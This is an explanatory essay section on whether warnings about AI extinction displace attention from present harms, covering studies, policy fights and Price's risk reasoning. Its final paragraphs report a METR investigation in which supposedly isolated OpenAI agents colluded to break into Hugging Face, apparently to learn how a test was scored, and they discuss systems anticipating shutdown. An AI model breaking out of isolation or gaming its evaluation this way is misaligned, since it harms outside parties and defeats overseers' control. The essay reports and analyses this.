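Ahmed has done the most detailed academic work on how these warnings gained influence. When she spoke to Hendrix, she was a fellow at Noble's newer UCLA centre, and UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* lists Noble among her mentors. But she began the research at Princeton with four colleagues, so it is not a product of C2i2.

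They started in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to AI safety through his FTX Future Fund. Ahmed told Overthink that they first looked at the fund to see who worked in the field. They found mostly people trained in computing, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. She asked her colleagues why the study would still matter if the community dissolved within a year. The fund collapsed along with Bankman-Fried's business, but the community kept growing.

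Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, call it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities:

- web forums and career advice
- forecasts about AI
- safety research
- prize competitions

To show how these fit together, they imagine a computer science student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and spends her free time on safety papers posted to the same forums. They argue that recruitment and research strengthen each other, and that members who later work in companies, universities and policy organisations take the community's ideas with them.

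*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed code of conduct for the field, takes the study seriously and accepts that AI safety relies heavily on trust and reputation and that a fairly small group has had outsized influence on policy. To remedy this, it would require researchers to share their work publicly so that outsiders can challenge it.

The study is better evidence of influence than of displacement. Close networks can spread true ideas as well as false ones, and Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine AI ethics or other parallel communities in depth, so they can't show that one field grew at another's expense. Their own paper also came out of a fairly close network. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the special issue of *First Monday* in which it appeared, told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's work. The editors did this because earlier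 reviewers had discouraged several contributors from writing about power. People in AI safety could give a similar reason for posting on their own forums.

Ahmed goes further in interviews. She told UCLA DataX that philanthropists pay to place journalists in major newsrooms, and that some of these journalists arrive with ideas from AI safety. She also said that around a fifth of the people on *Time*'s recent lists of influential figures in AI come from the field, whose ideas she considers niche. According to her, work on everyday harms gets far less money than the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most tasks, will solve all social problems. Money for that view includes money for building AGI, so the comparison doesn't show that warnings about extinction deprive research on present harms of funding.

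### The argument in 2026

The argument has continued since the two texts that provoked it. In May 2026 Bender told the BBC that alarming statements by AI companies were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She argued that the companies point to a machine that might one day destroy humanity so that people overlook environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

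That month Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna also criticised Senator Bernie Sanders, whom they might have expected to agree with. Sanders had just held a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" with Future of Life Institute co-founder Max Tegmark, computer scientist David Krueger and two Chinese experts. Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, played clips of the panel to Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher. Hanna complained that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour in asides but spent most of the event on doom. Maréchal said that talk of runaway machines shifts blame from the people who build, sell and promote AI to an imaginary being.

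Maréchal's point about blame is useful but only partly fits the panel. Krueger had said AI companies were deliberately designing systems to act without human oversight, and Bender admitted that Krueger sounded as if he was holding the companies responsible. Maréchal also claimed an "overwhelming scientific consensus" against the doomers, but no such consensus exists when Hinton and Bengio are among them.

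Sanders does not fit the displacement argument well. A few weeks earlier, Maréchal had attended a press conference he held with union leaders on AI and work, and she thought he had been "really on point" apart from a few lines in his opening remarks. Sanders had also complained that the Senate never seriously discussed the existential threat. Bender and Hanna replied that Senator Chuck Schumer had devoted one of his nine AI Insight Forums to it.

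## Replies from the safety side and the evidence on displacement

People in AI safety generally deny that their warnings make present harms harder to address. They also reject the charges that the warnings are self-serving and that the danger is guesswork.

### Public concern

The usual reply is that worries about AI reinforce one another, because people who hear a new reason to fear a technology rarely become calmer about the old ones. Those who make this reply think trade-offs are the exception, but they accept that some are real, because a funder with a fixed budget has to choose and some quick remedies for today's systems would fail on much stronger ones.

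Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, went looking for the causal links that the displacement argument needs. They listed four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction:

- more hype and investment
- policy debates dominated by executives who favour self-regulation
- companies that steer discussion towards the future
- politicians who legislate for machines that don't exist yet

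For each one, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take effort away from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues found little to support the links. Funding for generative AI had risen almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the fear. Executives have a lot of influence on policy, but tobacco and energy executives had it too, and they usually played risks down. As for politicians, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024 and signed several on deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues call the claims of distraction "largely unsupported", though they accept that some distraction may occur. For example, cleaning biased training data might do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

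Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. That is a reason to read the paper carefully, but its thin evidence is a bigger problem. The few examples it offers for each link show only that critics haven't proved their case. Critics could also make the more modest claim that executives were already powerful and talk of extinction gave them something useful to say.

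Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on ordinary people. In the first half of 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second. Each of three groups read five headlines and their opening lines on one topic: AI catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A fourth group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

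The catastrophe headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's ratings of present harms. The p-value is the chance of an effect at least as large as the one measured if the headlines made no difference, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses.

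| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Only one of these figures supports the critics. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less, and the result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. That result shouldn't be ignored, but the drop didn't recur in the third study, which had more participants and asked each about more outcomes. The article's title still overstates the finding. Hoes and Gilardi are more accurate in the text, where they say they "do not find consistent evidence" of distraction.

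Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, admitted in response to the study that he had been wrong about distraction. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished between the effects on individual opinion and on the coalitions that lobby for laws, and he thought neither fear had come true.

The experiments can't settle the second question because participants could rate every danger nine out of ten, whereas editors have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks, but their article relies on the ratings. Hoes was rightly careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

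Critics can also object that the experiments measured only the concern of Americans and Britons. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* includes the complaint that wealthy people in the global North worry about extinction while "remaining ignorant of actual suffering" in the South, and it gives misinformation in Kenya as an example of present harm. A survey of Americans and Britons can't show whether their governments and companies neglect Kenyans. But the complaint doesn't show that those governments and companies would give Kenyans more attention if nobody mentioned extinction.

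Extinction may not hold enough public attention to displace much. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the strongest. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the pause letter and the extinction statement, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues fear extinction themselves, but they advise others who share that fear to campaign on everyday harms instead. Some critics may find that opportunistic, but it would direct attention where they want it.

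### Funding and the law

The critics' better examples concern institutions, such as the fellowships in Congress that Metcalf complained about. In 2023 Grunewald made an early attempt to measure this kind of displacement, and Swoboda and colleagues draw on the results. Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had held steady or grown since the warnings became prominent, and ethics organisations were still raising money. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, more than its combined grants to the league from 2019 to 2021. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs.

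The best evidence for displacement was the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects connected to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally take up global problems, just as climate summits discuss warming rather than the loss of local habitats. That is reasonable, but it also means that the critics had to raise their concerns elsewhere.

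All of these indicators date from the first months after the warnings, too soon for most funders to have changed what they fund. Funding for all AI-related work was also growing after ChatGPT, so ethics organisations could have received more money than before but less than they would have without the warnings. There seems to be no later count of the same kind.

California and New York have both passed laws on frontier models, the most advanced AI models. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of these models to publish safety frameworks, share assessments of catastrophic risk and report serious incidents, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026).

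Safety laws such as New York's RAISE Act are unusual. Most state AI laws and bills concern bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. In Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), frontier models accounted for 2.9% of that year's bills and AI safety for 5.4%, compared with 11.7% for automated decisions and high-risk systems and 9.6% for employment. States also passed 67 laws on deepfakes in 2025, according to MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. By July 2026 they had enacted another 109 AI laws on a range of topics, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). These counts are a crude measure of attention, because one contested bill can take up more of a legislature's time than twenty easy ones, but they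 suggest that legislators have not forgotten present harms.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado seems at first to support the critics' case. In 2024 it became the first state to pass a broad law on the use of AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other necessities. The law would have given companies that made or used such systems a duty of care to avoid discrimination, and required those that used them to assess their impact and manage the risks. Colorado repealed these requirements in May 2026, before they had applied and four months after California's frontier law took effect. EPIC, an American privacy group, lists the repealed requirements in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

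The replacement mostly concerns notice. From January 2027, companies must tell people when they use automated technology in such a decision, and if the decision goes against someone, they must explain the technology's role within 30 days. According to Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), people may also correct false data and ask for a human to reconsider. But only the attorney general can enforce the law, and it creates no new right to sue, which is the remedy Noble most wants.

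The order of events makes it hard to blame AI safety for this. Governor Jared Polis, the attorney general and the main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised to revise the 2024 law almost as soon as Polis signed it, citing the technology industry's concerns, according to KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). A compromise failed in August 2025. Rodriguez said that "big tech" disliked its rules on liability, as quoted in Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*.

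Rodriguez tried again in 2026 to save the impact assessments. He told the Miami Herald that he gave up because venture capitalists and startups objected and he feared losing the whole deal (*After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite*, 2026). Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026) also names technology firms, investors and business leaders as the original objectors. None of these three news reports mentions an AI safety group among the law's opponents.

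Business started the retreat from Colorado's AI law, and opponents of "woke AI" joined later. In December 2025 President Trump issued an order against state AI laws that singled out Colorado's as one that might "force AI models to produce false results", as Colorado Politics' *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order* (2025) reported. The following April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn the law. The Justice Department (2026) joined the suit, and one of its officials accused such laws of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion). This probably added to the pressure to rewrite the law, but Colorado's leaders had already been trying to do so for almost two years.

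Musk signed the pause letter, and his company xAI later challenged a law against discrimination, which is awkward for anyone who wants to keep the two causes separate. But xAI based its challenge on the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, which have nothing to do with extinction.

Laws on frontier models met similar resistance. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a stricter forerunner of Senate Bill 53. Some of the industry's biggest names then spent millions opposing the milder version, according to Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. In New York, negotiators cut the proposed fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and the fine for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Mondaq. If companies regarded safety laws as an easy substitute for laws on present harms, they would have had less reason to fight them.

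Critics could still answer that legislators who have passed a safety law feel they have dealt with AI. Nobody can observe what Colorado would have done without the pause letter. But Connecticut passed a law against AI bias, mostly in employment, at about the time Colorado retreated, which is hard to explain if attention to safety had left legislators unwilling to regulate AI further.

### Who gains from the warnings

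Noble said in 2023 that the people behind the pause letter wanted to catch up with their competitors. By 2026 some calls to slow down came from the leading companies. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk backed him, as Axios reported that December in *AI leaders beg*.

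Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models, so a wish to catch up can't explain why their leaders would want to slow down. Noble could still be right about the 2023 letter, since Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were not behind it, but her explanation doesn't extend to the warnings in general.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made a different criticism, calling Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to the same Axios report. The term means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei had proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training runs, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Established companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than newcomers, and a compulsory wait might protect whichever company was ahead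 when it began.

The suspicion has some basis, since startups in Colorado objected to impact assessments partly because big firms would find them easier. But Amodei's plan is for frontier laboratories, and California's heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Small companies would escape most of the burden until they grew large. Sacks also has a stake in the debate, since he advises an administration that has fought state regulation of AI.

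None of this shows whether the warnings are true. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Motives matter much more when outsiders have to take someone's word for something, as they often do when a company describes a model it hasn't released, than when they can examine the argument themselves.

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that a good safety procedure should ignore attacks on the motives of people who raise an alarm, unless those attacks bear on the credibility of the advice. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice. The engineers' managers gave way, and seven people died. Price used to direct academic work at Cambridge's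 Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he too has an interest in the subject, and the same test should apply to his argument.

### How likely a danger has to be

Price mainly argues that a grave danger can deserve study even if it is unlikely. The worse an outcome would be, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Multiplying the chance of a disaster by the number of deaths it would cause gives the expected deaths, so a one in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people comes to 800,000.

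Institutions already set standards of proof according to which mistake is worse. An emergency department admits many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is worse. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. With AI, Price thinks the worse mistake would be to dismiss a real danger, so people who want to dismiss it carry the heavier burden of proof. He suggests commercial flying, with about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very rough guide to the most risk anyone should accept. The comparison is loose because extinction, unlike a plane crash, would leave no one to learn from it.

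An obvious objection is that this reasoning would let anyone stop anything by describing a big enough catastrophe. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a mugger persuades a victim to hand over money by promising an impossibly large reward. Price replies that we have to rely on experts, and that the probabilities some of them give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, which Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median answer was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. This figure measures opinion, and there are no earlier cases to check it against. But even a figure a hundred times lower would be one in 2,000, and few people would board a plane with that chance of crashing.

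The argument makes a persuasive case for research, but it doesn't establish how much money should go to extinction risk, or whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm. It also applies to dangers short of extinction. If the global inequality that Noble fears would be very hard to reverse, it deserves study before anyone can be sure it will happen. Price himself wants one community to work on both short-term and long-term risks.

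Some critics accept that a dangerous machine is possible but expect people to stop it in time. Swoboda and colleagues quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose advice on a doomsday computer is "don't build one". They agree that people will have chances to intervene and point out that the pause letter was an attempt to do so. They are less confident about later interventions, such as switching the machine off, because a system much cleverer than its makers might anticipate them.

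An incident in July 2026 makes containment look harder than Pinker suggests. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), the evaluator METR found that hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had worked together during a security test to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In most cases, they apparently did so to find out how the test was scored.

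This is the reward hacking that safety researchers had long described, on a scale that hurt another company. It is harder to dismiss than a company's own frightening story about its product, because an outside body investigated it. But it was far from an extinction threat. The agents seem to have broken in to get information about a test, not to harm people or seize power, and nothing METR found suggests that they could have survived a determined effort to shut them down. People still disagree about whether much more capable systems could. The break-in was a present harm, and people who have never worried about extinction have good reason to want OpenAI to answer for it.
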